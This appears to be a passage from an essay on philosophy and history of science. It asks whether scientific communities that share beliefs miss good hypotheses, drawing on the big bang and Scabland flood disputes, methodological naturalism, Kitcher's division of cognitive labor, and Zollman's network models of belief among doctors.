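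Pope Pius XII gave Hoyle's side some reason for suspicion. In 1951 he told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that modern science had confirmed that the universe had a creator. Lemaître was deeply unhappy about this because he thought his theory was still a hypothesis, and that it left a materialist free to deny God. He spoke to the Pope's science adviser and dissuaded the Pope from making further claims of this kind.

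Religion did not divide the two sides neatly. The cosmologist William McCrea was a Christian who supported the steady-state theory, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington was a Quaker who found the idea of a beginning repugnant. Before the war, some people favoured continuous creation on religious grounds, because they preferred a God who was always at work to one who wound up the universe and let it run down.

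The steady-state theorists also had a good scientific argument. Astronomers could estimate the age of an expanding universe from how fast the galaxies were moving apart, and in the 1940s they got about two billion years or less, which was younger than the Earth. Lemaître could lengthen the history of the universe by adjusting a term in Einstein's equations called the cosmological constant, but his opponents regarded this as a fudge. The steady-state theory, however, required matter to appear from nothing, which violated the conservation of energy. Better measurements in the early 1950s raised the estimated age of the universe above that of the Earth, which removed the steady-state theorists' best objection.

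Martin Ryle, a radio astronomer at Cambridge, set out to disprove the steady-state theory by counting radio sources, most of which are distant galaxies. A telescope four times as sensitive can detect the same kind of source twice as far away, and so in eight times the volume of space. If such sources fill space evenly, it should find eight times as many. More generally, the number of sources brighter than S should be proportional to S^(−3/2). Ryle found more faint sources than this predicts. Because their radio waves take billions of years to reach us, we see distant sources as they were long ago, so the excess meant that there had been more of them in the past, which the steady-state theory rules out.

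Ryle's first results were unreliable. Australian astronomers contradicted the survey he presented in 1954, and critics disputed the next one in 1958. By 1961 he had much better figures, which other observers confirmed. Then in 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported a faint microwave glow from every direction in the sky. Big-bang theorists had predicted such radiation as a remnant of a hot early universe, and the steady-state theory had no good explanation for it. Most cosmologists soon gave up the steady-state theory, although Hoyle defended versions of it until his death in 2001.

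Lemaître and later George Gamow worked on the big bang throughout, despite other scientists' dislike of a cosmic beginning. The clearest candidate for a discovery this dislike delayed is the background radiation, which Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted in 1948 and Penzias and Wilson found by accident 17 years later. In *The First Three Minutes* (1977), the physicist Steven Weinberg blames the delay mostly on physicists' difficulty in taking any theory of the early universe seriously, along with poor communication between theorists and observers. On his account, a prejudice against creation can explain at most a small part of the delay.

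Hoyle's theory may also have saved some time. It made a definite prediction, which gave Ryle a reason to improve his counts. If the universe had no hot beginning, its elements must have formed somewhere else, and in 1957 Hoyle and three colleagues showed how stars could produce nearly all of them. Stars could not produce enough helium, though, and in 1964 Hoyle and Roger Tayler calculated how a hot big bang could have made it. Hoyle disliked that hypothesis, but he pursued it and helped provide some of the evidence for it.

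### A flood in Washington State

Colleagues were less receptive to the American geologist J Harlen Bretz. In 1923 he described the Channeled Scabland, a region of eastern Washington State where dry canyons, huge potholes and abandoned waterfalls cut through hard volcanic rock. One of these waterfalls, Dry Falls, is more than twice as high as Niagara. Bretz soon argued that a single enormous flood had carved the region in a very short time near the end of the last ice age.

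Most geologists then believed that slow processes still visible today had shaped nearly all landscapes. This belief had a good record. A century earlier, Adam Sedgwick and others had given up Noah's flood as an explanation because of the evidence. Geologists were proud of having got rid of biblical catastrophes, and Bretz later recalled that his critics had seen a flood that tore up thousands of square miles as a return to the dark ages of geology.

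They also had a serious scientific objection, which was that Bretz could not say where the water came from. At a meeting in Washington, D.C. in 1927, several geologists from the United States Geological Survey criticised his theory, though some of them had never seen the Scabland. James Gilluly suggested that many much smaller floods could have produced the same landscape over a long period. Bretz had considered whether a volcano had melted the ice sheet, but he had no evidence of a suitable eruption.

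Joseph Pardee, another geologist at the Survey, had already described the likely source in 1910, when he published evidence that an ice dam once held back a vast lake in western Montana, now called glacial Lake Missoula. Bretz had begun to connect the lake with his flood by the early 1930s. In 1940 Pardee reported ridges of gravel on the old lake bed, some of them about 15 metres high. They were ripple marks, like those in stream sand but hundreds of times larger. Only deep, fast water could have made them, so the lake must have emptied suddenly.

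Bretz returned to the Scabland in the 1950s and found more giant ripples, which persuaded many of the remaining doubters. In 1965 an international party of geologists toured the region and telegraphed him that they were all catastrophists now. The Geological Society of America gave him its highest award in 1979, when he was in his nineties. By then geologists were finding evidence that the lake had filled and emptied dozens of times, so Gilluly had been partly right about repeated floods, though he greatly underestimated their size.

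The theory took about 40 years to win general acceptance, and the shared belief in slow change does not explain the whole delay. Until 1940 there was little evidence of a source for the water, and a careful geologist could reasonably have doubted the flood. The doubt that continued for another 15 to 25 years is harder to excuse. Even the early doubts might have ended sooner if more critics had gone to Washington State to look, which would have taken them a few weeks.

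More religious believers in geology probably would not have helped. The belief that delayed acceptance of Bretz's flood theory was about how geology works, and Christian and atheist geologists shared it. A young-Earth creationist would have welcomed a flood but wanted one that covered the whole world a few thousand years ago, and there is no evidence of that in the Scabland. Bretz's colleagues needed someone else who would take a local catastrophe seriously. In both this dispute and the one over the big bang, scientists distrusted a naturalistic hypothesis because it resembled a religious one.

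### The rule against supernatural explanations

Methodological naturalism is the rule that scientific explanations may not appeal to supernatural causes, so scientists do not consider some supernatural hypotheses at all. The rule differs from atheism, because a religious chemist can follow it at work and still believe in God. But if a shared belief has narrowed secular science, this rule is the first one to examine. Hoyle relied on a similar rule when he objected to the Big Bang theory, which turned out to be right, because it gave the universe a beginning with causes unknown to science.

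The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga thinks believers need not follow the rule of methodological naturalism. In *When Faith and Reason Clash* (1991) and *Methodological Naturalism?* (1997), he argued that a Christian who wants to understand the world should use everything she knows, including what she knows by faith. His example was a 1990 paper by the economist Herbert Simon that tried to explain why people such as Mother Teresa sacrifice themselves for others. Simon argued that they readily accept what society teaches them and cannot easily tell which lessons harm their own interests. Plantinga objected that a Christian would not think such people had failed to see their own interests.

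Plantinga made a related argument about evolution. He said that an atheist has to believe something like it happened, because she has no other explanation of living things, while a theist can consider whether God used evolution or did something else. Suppose an atheist gives a 99 percent probability to the hypothesis that life arose by unguided chemistry, and a theist gives it 50 percent. A laboratory result that is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true raises the theist's probability to 75 percent and the atheist's to 99.7 percent. Neither has made a mistake, but the theist has more reason to ask how good the evidence is. Plantinga accepted that there is excellent evidence for an old Earth. He also allowed for a common science that uses only premises everyone shares, alongside the science that Christians and others would pursue from their own premises.

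Ernan McMullin, a philosopher and Catholic priest who taught at the same university, replied in *Plantinga's Defense of Special Creation* (1991). He had no objection to Christians drawing on their faith to understand the world but did not want to call the result science. A Hindu or an atheist can repeat a chemist's experiment and check her reasoning, but neither has any reason to accept a premise that comes from Christian revelation. McMullin also disagreed with Plantinga about how likely a Christian should consider special creation. Augustine, the fifth-century theologian, held that God planted the seeds of everything that would later develop in the world from the start. On that view, God has no need to intervene to make new species, so a theist's prior for special creation should be low.

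McMullin is right that a science needs premises its members can check together. Plantinga could reply that his common science already provides them, and that whether work from Christian premises is called science matters less than whether anyone does it. Christian colleges are free to do it. But a community founded on a premise may have no way to give it up. The creationist institutes, which already work from their own premises, illustrate this danger in Plantinga's proposal.

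Many defenders of methodological naturalism treat it as a fixed part of science. In the 2005 court case over teaching intelligent design in Dover, Pennsylvania, Judge John Jones called it a ground rule of science and held that intelligent design broke it. Defenders usually argue that nobody can test a claim about an all-powerful being, since a believer can attribute any result to God's will. Eugenie Scott, then head of the National Center for Science Education, argued that an experimenter has to hold some causes constant, which is impossible with God.

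Another reason is that supernatural explanations stop research. Newton thought God had set the planets in their orbits. As Brown recounts, Laplace later explained the arrangement of the solar system as the result of a cloud of gas condensing under its own gravity. If astronomers had been satisfied with Newton's answer, they would have had no reason to look for Laplace's. William Worraker's appeal to supernatural cooling during the Flood likewise gives creationists no reason to look for a natural cause. Plantinga conceded that such explanations can stop research, but pointed out that this does not make them false.

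Maarten Boudry, Stefaan Blancke and Johan Braeckman are firm critics of creationism, but they think it is a mistake to oppose it with a fixed rule against supernatural explanations. In *How Not to Attack Intelligent Design Creationism* (2010), they argued that methodological naturalism is a provisional rule justified by experience. People have proposed supernatural causes for lightning, disease and the variety of living things, and natural explanations have repeatedly done better. Scientists therefore have good reason to expect the next supernatural explanation to fail too, but they could change their minds if one succeeded.

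On this view, science can test many supernatural claims, because they often have observable consequences. In 2006 Herbert Benson and colleagues published a trial of prayer with 1,802 heart-surgery patients. Among patients who did not know whether anyone in the trial was praying for them, 52 percent of those who received prayers had complications, compared with 51 percent of those who did not. Among patients who knew they were receiving prayers, 59 percent had complications. The trial tested the claim that prayer reduces complications, though a believer can still say that God refuses to take part in experiments. If the patients who received prayers had had half as many complications, a scientist who held the fixed rule would have had to keep looking for a natural cause, however unlikely, or leave the result unexplained.

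The provisional rule seems the better of the two. It gives supernatural explanations a low prior, as geologists do for a young Earth and physicists do for a perpetual-motion machine. People can still pursue such an explanation, but they need evidence before accepting it. The rule also answers the creationist complaint that science excludes God by definition. Its weakness is that it relies on the past failures of supernatural explanations, which would prove little if nobody had seriously tested them. For much of the history of science, however, most of the people looking for natural causes believed in God and would have been delighted to find evidence of his work.

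### Secular science and the creationist institutes

The two communities differ most obviously in how people get in. The Institute for Creation Research requires a signature on its creed every year, while a biology department requires a degree and the approval of colleagues. Barnes and colleagues found that evangelicals may win that approval a little less readily, but a slightly lower rating is a much smaller barrier than a creed. In 2009 some scientists questioned whether Francis Collins, an outspoken evangelical, should run the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, but the Senate confirmed him unanimously, according to the Pew Research Center.

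Secular science has no doctrine comparable to a fixed age of the Earth. Methodological naturalism comes closest, and those who treat it as permanent rule out supernatural explanations in advance, but it doesn't determine what a geologist will find. If radiometric dating had given an age of 6,000 years, an atheist could have accepted it without believing in God, though she would have had to rethink a good deal of biology.

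Secular scientists accepted both a beginning of the universe and a giant flood once the evidence was strong, despite the religious associations of each. The RATE group accepted that an enormous amount of radioactive decay had occurred but still believed the Earth was young. This comparison is slightly unfair to the creationists, because nobody had to give up atheism to accept the big bang or Bretz's flood. Strong evidence for a miracle would be a harder test for secular scientists. They have not yet faced that test, so we can't be sure they would do better than the creationists did.

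The secular community also contains a wider range of beliefs. About a third of the American scientists in Pew's survey believed in God, and in India and Turkey most scientists belong to a religion. The range is much narrower in the National Academy, where only 7 percent of members believed in a God who answers prayer. But cosmologists argued with a priest about the beginning of the universe for more than thirty years, and nobody had to leave the profession for taking his side. Staff at the Institute for Creation Research could not have a similar argument with each other about the age of the Earth.

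## Dividing the work among people who believe the same things

A department of atheists could test a hypothesis that none of them believed, as long as one of them had a reason to work on it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that ambition can be that reason. If he is right, a community needs diversity of belief less than the argument against uniform communities implies.

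### Ten chemists and two methods

In the 1780s chemists were choosing between the phlogiston theory, on which burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Kitcher imagines that on the morning of 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51 to 49, and that an experiment by Lavoisier then reversed the figures. If every chemist had worked on the better-supported theory, they would all have worked on phlogiston that morning and dropped it once they heard the result. With the evidence so evenly balanced, the community would do better to keep some people on each theory. Kitcher also thinks geology benefited because Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent.

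The chemists could believe one theory and pursue the other, as Hoyle did when he worked out how a hot big bang would make helium. But a chemist who cares only about whether her own beliefs are true has no reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false. She would also have to care about what the whole community finds out, or about something other than truth.

Kitcher's main example is a molecule whose structure many chemists want to know. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess at structures and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. The more people use a method, the likelier it is to succeed, but in the simplest version each extra person adds less than the one before:

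chance of success with n people = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k sets how quickly its chance approaches p as people are added. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

Suppose there are ten chemists, k is 0.3, and p is 60 percent for X-rays and 30 percent for guesswork (these numbers are invented). Each chemist wants to be using the method that finds the answer, but doesn't know what the others will do. All ten therefore choose X-rays, because one person working alone is twice as likely to succeed with X-rays as with guesswork. Together they have a 57 percent chance of success. The tenth chemist adds only one percentage point to that chance, but would add almost eight by trying guesswork instead. The best division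 is six on X-rays and four on guesswork, which gives a 71 percent chance.

### What a prize changes

Now suppose that the chemists care only about winning a prize for finding the structure, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of winning is then her method's chance of success divided by the number of chemists using that method.

| On X-rays | On guesswork | Chance that the community succeeds | Chance of the prize for each person on X-rays | Chance of the prize for each person on guesswork |
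|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% | 5.7% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 64% | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 70% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% | 8.3% | 5.2% |

When all ten use X-rays, one can raise her chance from 5.7 to 7.8 percent by switching to guesswork. A second person gains by following her, but a third would lose, so eight stay with X-rays and two use guesswork. The community's chance rises to 68 percent, most of the way to its maximum, even though all ten still think X-rays are more promising.

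Seeking the prize does not always divide the work this well. If p for guesswork is 20 percent instead of 30, the first person to leave X-rays would lower her own chance of the prize. All ten chemists therefore stay, with a 57 percent chance of success, though putting seven on X-rays and three on guesswork would give 65 percent. With ten chemists and this value of k, the community gains from having somebody on guesswork as long as X-rays are less than about 15 times as promising, but a prize-seeker will switch only if they are less than about 2.7 times as promising. Between those two limits, nobody who is seeking the prize will try guesswork, though a chemist who believed in it might.

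A method may also need several people before it makes much progress. Suppose that one person achieves 16 percent of what a method can do, two achieve half and four achieve all of it, and that p is again 60 percent for X-rays and 30 percent for the other method. If ten people work on X-rays, each has a 6 percent chance of the prize. Someone who switches alone has a chance of less than 5 percent, but two who switch together have 7.5 percent each. Kitcher therefore saw some value in laboratory directors who can take their students with them when they change methods.

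Unequal credit can help too. According to *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (2016), Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren showed that a community may do best if researchers who are already famous get more than an even share. In the example, if one famous chemist working on X-rays took 30 percent of the credit for any success with them, a third colleague would find it worthwhile to leave and try a new idea.

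### Rewarding only the first discoverer

Scientists are supposed to give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, so a chemist who finds a structure a week after someone else may get no credit for years of equally good work. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Michael Strevens (2003) explains this rule as a way of allocating researchers. He argues that it suits science because society gains little more when the same thing is discovered a second time.

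Hannah Rubin and Mike Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, give a numerical version of his model. A hundred scientists choose between two research programmes, and this time both might succeed. With n people, the stronger programme succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) and the weaker one with probability n/(n + 50). The best division is 70 to 30, which gives a 92 percent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 91 percent if everyone joins the stronger programme.

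We can use these formulas to see what the priority rule is for. Suppose the community rewarded people for whatever they added to their own programme's chance of success. About 61 of the 100 would join the weaker programme, where an extra person makes more difference, and the overall chance of success would be no better than if nobody had joined it. The weaker programme often succeeds when the stronger one does too, so the community would often reward the same discovery twice. Under the priority rule, people in the weaker programme get nothing when the stronger one makes the discovery first, so fewer of them join.

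In real science, runners-up still get much of the credit. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2020), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races between teams of structural biologists, who work out the shapes of molecules such as proteins. In more than 1,600 races, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), the losing paper got 21 percent fewer citations over five years but was only 2.6 percent less likely to be published.

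This helps the losers, but it weakens the incentive to spread out. If everyone on a successful method eventually received about four-fifths of the winner's credit, each of the ten chemists on X-rays could expect 46 percent of a full prize, and none would try guesswork for 8 percent. The tenth team to publish a structure presumably gets much less than the second, so the real incentive must be somewhere in between.

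The second team's work may also be more useful than Strevens allows. Felipe Romero (2017) objects that Strevens's defence of the priority rule assumes that findings replicate, while the rule discourages scientists from checking whether they do. A community whose members all expected the same result would have even less reason to check it.

### What researchers know about each other

The ten chemists could do these sums because they knew how many people were using each method and how its chances of success depended on that number. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg doubt that scientists usually know either, and they simulate what happens when scientists don't.

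Their 500 simulated scientists chose between two projects that were equally likely to succeed with enough people, though one needed more. Each scientist picked the project she thought she would add most to, but she could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain distance, which stood for how easily people communicate. When everyone could see everyone, they spread out over both projects, much as Kitcher and Strevens would expect. When each could see roughly a third of the others, a majority worked on the easier project, which was a serious misallocation. When each could see less than about an eighth, nobody worked on the harder one.

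A scientist who can see only 50 people on the easy project thinks it is short of staff and joins it, when there may be hundreds more. Scientists could estimate the total from the colleagues they know, but those colleagues tend to work on similar things, so the estimate would be biased.

Muldoon and Weisberg then let each scientist see all the others again, but gave them different beliefs about how easy each project was. These beliefs were right on average. This did less damage. Between 1 and 7 percent of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, or nearly 12 percent when one project was much easier than the other. Most of the mistakes again favoured the easier project, though in a community of 50 most favoured the harder one.

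The most interesting result for the argument against uniform communities came when the scientists had incomplete information about their colleagues and also disagreed about how easy the projects were. When their information was still fairly good, they did worse than with either problem alone. But when they could see only a few colleagues, the disagreement improved the division of work, because some people overestimated how easy the harder project was and worked on it anyway. Muldoon and Weisberg say the two distortions cancel out and don't think this teaches us much, but I think it matters more than that. Few scientists know what everyone in their field is doing, so a minority with mistaken beliefs can keep a neglected project going when purely self-interested scientists would have abandoned it.

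Muldoon and Weisberg also ask what it means for a project to have a 25 percent chance of success. Phlogiston chemists were never going to explain combustion, however many of them tried, so their real chance was presumably zero. The figures have to be people's estimates, and estimates differ. People with the same training and beliefs would tend to make similar estimates, so a uniform community might come closer to Kitcher's assumption. But if its members all underestimate a project's chances, their ambition will lead them all to avoid it.

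The priority rule can make this worse. Muldoon and Weisberg found that when two projects were equally easy but one had better prospects, too many scientists joined the better one. A rule that favours the most likely winner draws even more scientists to the better project and may leave nobody on the other. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself later examined ways the quest for credit can leave one programme badly overcrowded.

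### Hypotheses that credit does not reach

Offering a prize could not have led physicists in 1900 to work on relativity, because nobody had thought of it. Credit is also a weak motive when everyone has thought of a hypothesis and considers it hopeless. In the earlier example, most researchers thought the gout drug had a one in a thousand chance of slowing dementia. If one of them could instead work on an ordinary project with an even chance of success, the drug would have to bring him 500 times as much credit to be worth the same effort. A dementia treatment might well bring that much, but no amount of credit would be enough if he thought the drug had no chance at all.

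Kitcher also considers scientists who want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory. He finds that they divide themselves between two theories in proportion to each theory's probability, as long as the probabilities are fairly close. If the same rule held for a hypothesis with a one in a thousand chance of being true, only one person in a community of a thousand would pursue it, and that person might not get far alone.

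Funders could offer bigger rewards for risky work. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, found in simulations that such incentives had a small but significant effect on a community's progress. Remco Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, is less hopeful. In his model, researchers trade off a project's impact against its chance of success and the time it takes, and credit is proportional to impact. Doubling the credit for everything changes nobody's choice, because it doubles the value of safe projects too. Whether someone takes risks depends mostly on what sort of work she is suited to, and there is no reason to expect the right number of people to be suited to risky work.

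In a uniform community, the people who award credit also share the low prior. An ambitious atheist might run a trial of prayer, hoping that a positive result would make her famous. But her colleagues would probably suspect a mistake and, like the sceptics about the gout drug, would need several good results to change their minds. She may have to wait a long time for her fame, and meanwhile she needs money for a second trial.

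Some evidence suggests that referees judge unusual proposals harshly. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a study that found the European Research Council, a major public funder, was biased against applicants with a history of high-risk research. Most of the bias against the riskiest applicants arose at the first stage, when panel members had only a short project description and a CV, and so had to rely heavily on their priors.

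A badly designed incentive scheme can add to the problem. In a pilot at the US National Science Foundation, applicants reviewed one another's proposals and earned a bonus for the quality of their reviews. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) warns that the bonus discourages reviewers from supporting a risky proposal if they think others in the group won't. Even a reviewer who liked the gout drug would then have a reason to mark it down.

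Journals may be fairer to novel work than funders are. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, contradicts the common view that reviewers are biased against novelty. This would make sense if the main obstacle to novel work is getting the first results, since a journal's referees can assess a finished experiment, while a funder's referees have to guess how it will turn out. But fairer journals don't help researchers who never get funded, because they have no results to submit.

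Finished work can also go unrewarded if colleagues see no use for it. Rubin and Schneider give the example of Grete Hermann. In 1932 John von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Hermann found a flaw in it in 1935, but few people knew of her criticism and it had no impact. John Bell found the same flaw in the 1960s and got the credit. By then a deterministic theory had reproduced the results of quantum mechanics, so physicists had a reason to wonder where the proof had gone wrong.

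## Communities whose members start from different beliefs

Researchers who disagree can spread out over rival hypotheses without the incentive of a prize, because each can work on the one she believes. But they also read each other's results, and a few misleading ones can lead them all to the same wrong view. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) used computer simulations in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* to study how much of each other's work members of a community should see.

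### Four doctors and a new drug

In Zollman's model, which he adapted from the economists Bala and Goyal, people repeatedly choose between two options, such as an old and a new drug for the same disease. Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which. Each person starts with a random probability that the new drug is better. She gives a batch of patients whichever drug she thinks is better, and never tries the other just to learn about it. She then sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, updates her probability by Bayes' rule, and chooses again.

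Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new drug cures either 60 or 40 percent of patients, and that the true rate is 60. With each cure, the odds that the new drug is better rise by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and with each failure they fall by the same factor. Five cures in ten patients leave the odds unchanged, while four cures in ten divide them by 2.25.

Four doctors, Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, see all of each other's results. At first only Ada and Ben think the new drug is better, so only they use it. Ada cures five of her ten patients and Ben cures four of his. These results lower Ben's probability that the new drug is better to 40 percent, and he goes back to the old drug. In the second round only Ada uses the new drug. She cures four of ten patients and goes back to the old drug too.

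| Probability that the new drug is better | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| After round 1 (9 cures in 20) | 64% | 40% | 23% | 10% |
| After round 2 (4 cures in 10) | 44% | 23% | 12% | 5% |

The new drug is still better, but the doctors will never find out, because all four now use the old drug and so learn nothing about the new one. They made no mistakes in their reasoning and needed only a little bad luck, since a drug that cures 60 percent of patients will cure four or fewer out of ten about one time in six.

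Suppose instead that Ada and Ben each exchange results with Cleo and Dan but not with each other, and that people pass on only their own results. Ada never hears about Ben's bad round, so she is still at 80 percent after the first round. Her own bad second round lowers this to 64 percent, and she keeps using the new drug. If she then cures seven patients in the next round and six in the one after, she reaches 95 percent. Cleo, who has seen all these results, is back up to 60 percent and tries the new drug herself. Ben can see Cleo's results, so he may return to it as well.

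### Sparse networks and stubborn people

Zollman's simulations also showed that groups with more connections reached agreement faster but agreed on the worse option more often. He compared groups of three to ten people in which everyone saw everyone's results with groups in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results. He also tried every possible network of six people.

In a later version from 2010, Zollman also varied how stubborn people were. Each person starts as if she had already treated some patients. If she starts as if she had cured six out of ten, and then cures only three of her next ten, her estimate of the drug's success rate falls from 60 to 45 percent. If she starts as if she had cured 600 out of 1,000, the same results lower her estimate only to 59.7 percent, and she keeps using the drug.

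Stubbornness, like a sparse network, kept groups from abandoning a drug too early. When people's starting beliefs were very hard to shift, the fully connected groups became the most reliable, because nobody gave up on a drug after one bad round and everyone eventually saw enough evidence to agree. But rings of very stubborn people did badly because each person saw too little evidence to change her mind, and many of these groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

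Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning differences of belief that last long enough for people to test the rival hypotheses and then give way to agreement. Diversity has no value of its own in his model, because once the evidence is good enough, anyone still using the worse drug is harming patients.

### The history of ulcers

Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer disease, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In 1875 the bacteriologists Bottcher and Letulle proposed that bacteria caused ulcers, and at about the same time others began to blame stomach acid. Before 1900, several researchers saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of humans and other mammals. In 1915 doctors found that antacids relieved the symptoms.

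In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people. He had used a stain that barely shows the bacterium that causes ulcers, though a silver stain would have shown it clearly. On the usual account, his study led almost everyone to drop the hypothesis that bacteria were responsible. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities fined him.

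By the late 1970s it was clear that acid-reducing drugs controlled ulcers without curing them. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw spiral bacteria in a human stomach, and he and Barry Marshall then studied them. At first few colleagues believed them. Marshall became so frustrated that he drank a solution of the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, fell ill, and cured himself with antibiotics. Other researchers eventually confirmed that the bacterium is the main cause of ulcers, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

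Zollman thinks Palmer's study was too widely read. If fewer people had seen it, or if more had been too stubborn to believe it, somebody might have kept working on bacteria.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, doubt that Palmer's study led researchers to give up on bacteria as a cause of ulcers. They searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before the study. Of the 162 papers, 145 mentioned acid. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Most researchers seem to have given up on bacteria before Palmer's study was published.

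Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and other researchers could not reproduce their results. Surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion treated ulcers quite well. Many doctors also blamed stress or a certain personality type, so acid and bacteria were never the only candidate causes. And if everyone had read Palmer's study, somebody should have noticed the problem with his stain, which an earlier paper he cited had pointed out. Radomski and colleagues think it may be hard to find any historical case in which too much communication led a whole community to abandon a good hypothesis.

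Their search covered only English-language papers in one database, so it may have missed some relevant work. But bacteria could have been a popular explanation in 1953 only if the search missed a great deal.

The revised history fits Zollman's model less well, but it better illustrates the argument against uniform communities. Throughout this period, researchers kept finding bacteria in stomachs and dismissing them as accidental. According to Dorer, Talarico and Salama (2009), in *Helicobacter pylori's Unconventional Role in Health and Disease*, people thought the stomach was too acidic for more than a few microbes to live there. This resembles the invented gout drug case, in which nobody paid for a trial because everyone shared a low prior. But a dissenter would only have needed to believe that bacteria could live in acid, a belief unrelated to religion or politics.

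### When fewer connections help

An experimenter can change who talks to whom in a group of five or ten people, but Zollman (2025) points out that doing so with thousands would be very difficult. To judge how far to trust a result like his, researchers mostly have to rerun the simulation with different settings.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) reports that sparse networks help only when the problem is very hard. Zollman had given his two options success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent. A trial would need about two million patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. In groups of ten people who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent.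 This makes sense because about 3,100 patients are enough to detect a difference of 2.5 points, and about half of the ten people will start with the better option, treating some 5,000 patients in the first round.

Larger groups also had less need for a sparse network. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups chose the better option 99.12 percent of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. Groups connected in a ring always chose it but took 1,977 rounds, or about 165 years if each round lasted a month.

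Rosenstock and colleagues also note that it would be odd to tell scientists to share less data when data are scarce. They would rather have people who keep testing both options, or require more evidence before scientists drop a theory. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise conclude that having fewer connections is only one of several ways to stop a community from agreeing too soon. The case for transient diversity is therefore stronger than the fairly weak case for sparse networks, since Rosenstock and colleagues found transient diversity necessary in all the models they discussed.

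### Bias and distrust

Even Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to attack dominant theories, wrote that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress". Some researchers have tested this idea by giving the people in Zollman's model a confirmation bias, which makes them resist evidence against what they already believe. In one version, people always accept their own results but sometimes reject a colleague's, and they reject it more often if it seemed unlikely to them beforehand. At one setting, a person who had given a result a 5 percent chance accepts it only 22 percent of the time.

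Groups with this moderate bias took longer to agree, but they agreed on the better option more often than unbiased groups. As with sparse networks, the bias made little difference when the problem was easy. In a version with stronger bias, people threw out every result they considered too unlikely. Many groups then split permanently into two camps, and when the cutoff was strict, fewer people ended up believing the truth. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, since some bias may help a group learn but too much prevents it. In a talk on a similar model, Zollman warned that small changes in social structure can turn a biased community from excellent to abysmal. Nobody knows how biased real scientists are on this scale, so encouraging them to be more biased would be risky.

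People can also reject a result because of who reports it. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, simulated people who trust a colleague's results less the more they disagree with her. Their rule for updating on uncertain evidence can be simplified to this:

change in belief = (1 − m × d) × the change if she fully trusted the result

Here d is the gap between the two people's probabilities, and m sets how quickly trust falls as the gap grows. When m × d reaches 1, she ignores the result completely.

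Suppose that m is 2, and that a believer is 60 percent confident that the new drug is better, while a sceptic is 25 percent confident. The believer gives the drug to ten patients and cures seven, which raises the believer's confidence to 88 percent. If the sceptic fully trusted this result, her confidence would rise to 63 percent. But because the two started 35 points apart, she moves only 30 percent of the way, to 36 percent. The gap is now 52 points, so she ignores whatever the believer reports next. Since she uses only the old drug, she has no results of her own to change her mind.

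Across all their settings, O'Connor and Weatherall found that half of the groups split permanently, 40 percent agreed on the better option and 10 percent agreed on the worse one. These figures depend on the settings they chose, but groups without this distrust never split. Every member saw all the results, so poor communication did not cause the splits. When m was 1, no split was permanent, but agreement typically took two or three times as long as without distrust.

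Doctors disagree about how to treat Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Some believe that it can persist after a short course of antibiotics and prescribe much longer courses. Most disagree, and randomised trials have found no benefit from long courses. Each side can read the other's studies but distrusts the people who wrote them. Such distrust can be sensible, because a colleague who has been wrong before may well be careless, but people inside a dispute find it hard to tell which side is mistaken.

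Distrust is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve a department by hiring people with a very different worldview. The simulated people distrust each other only because they disagree about the two options. If real scientists also distrust colleagues because of their religion or politics, newcomers' results will change fewer minds, even on questions unrelated to religion or politics.

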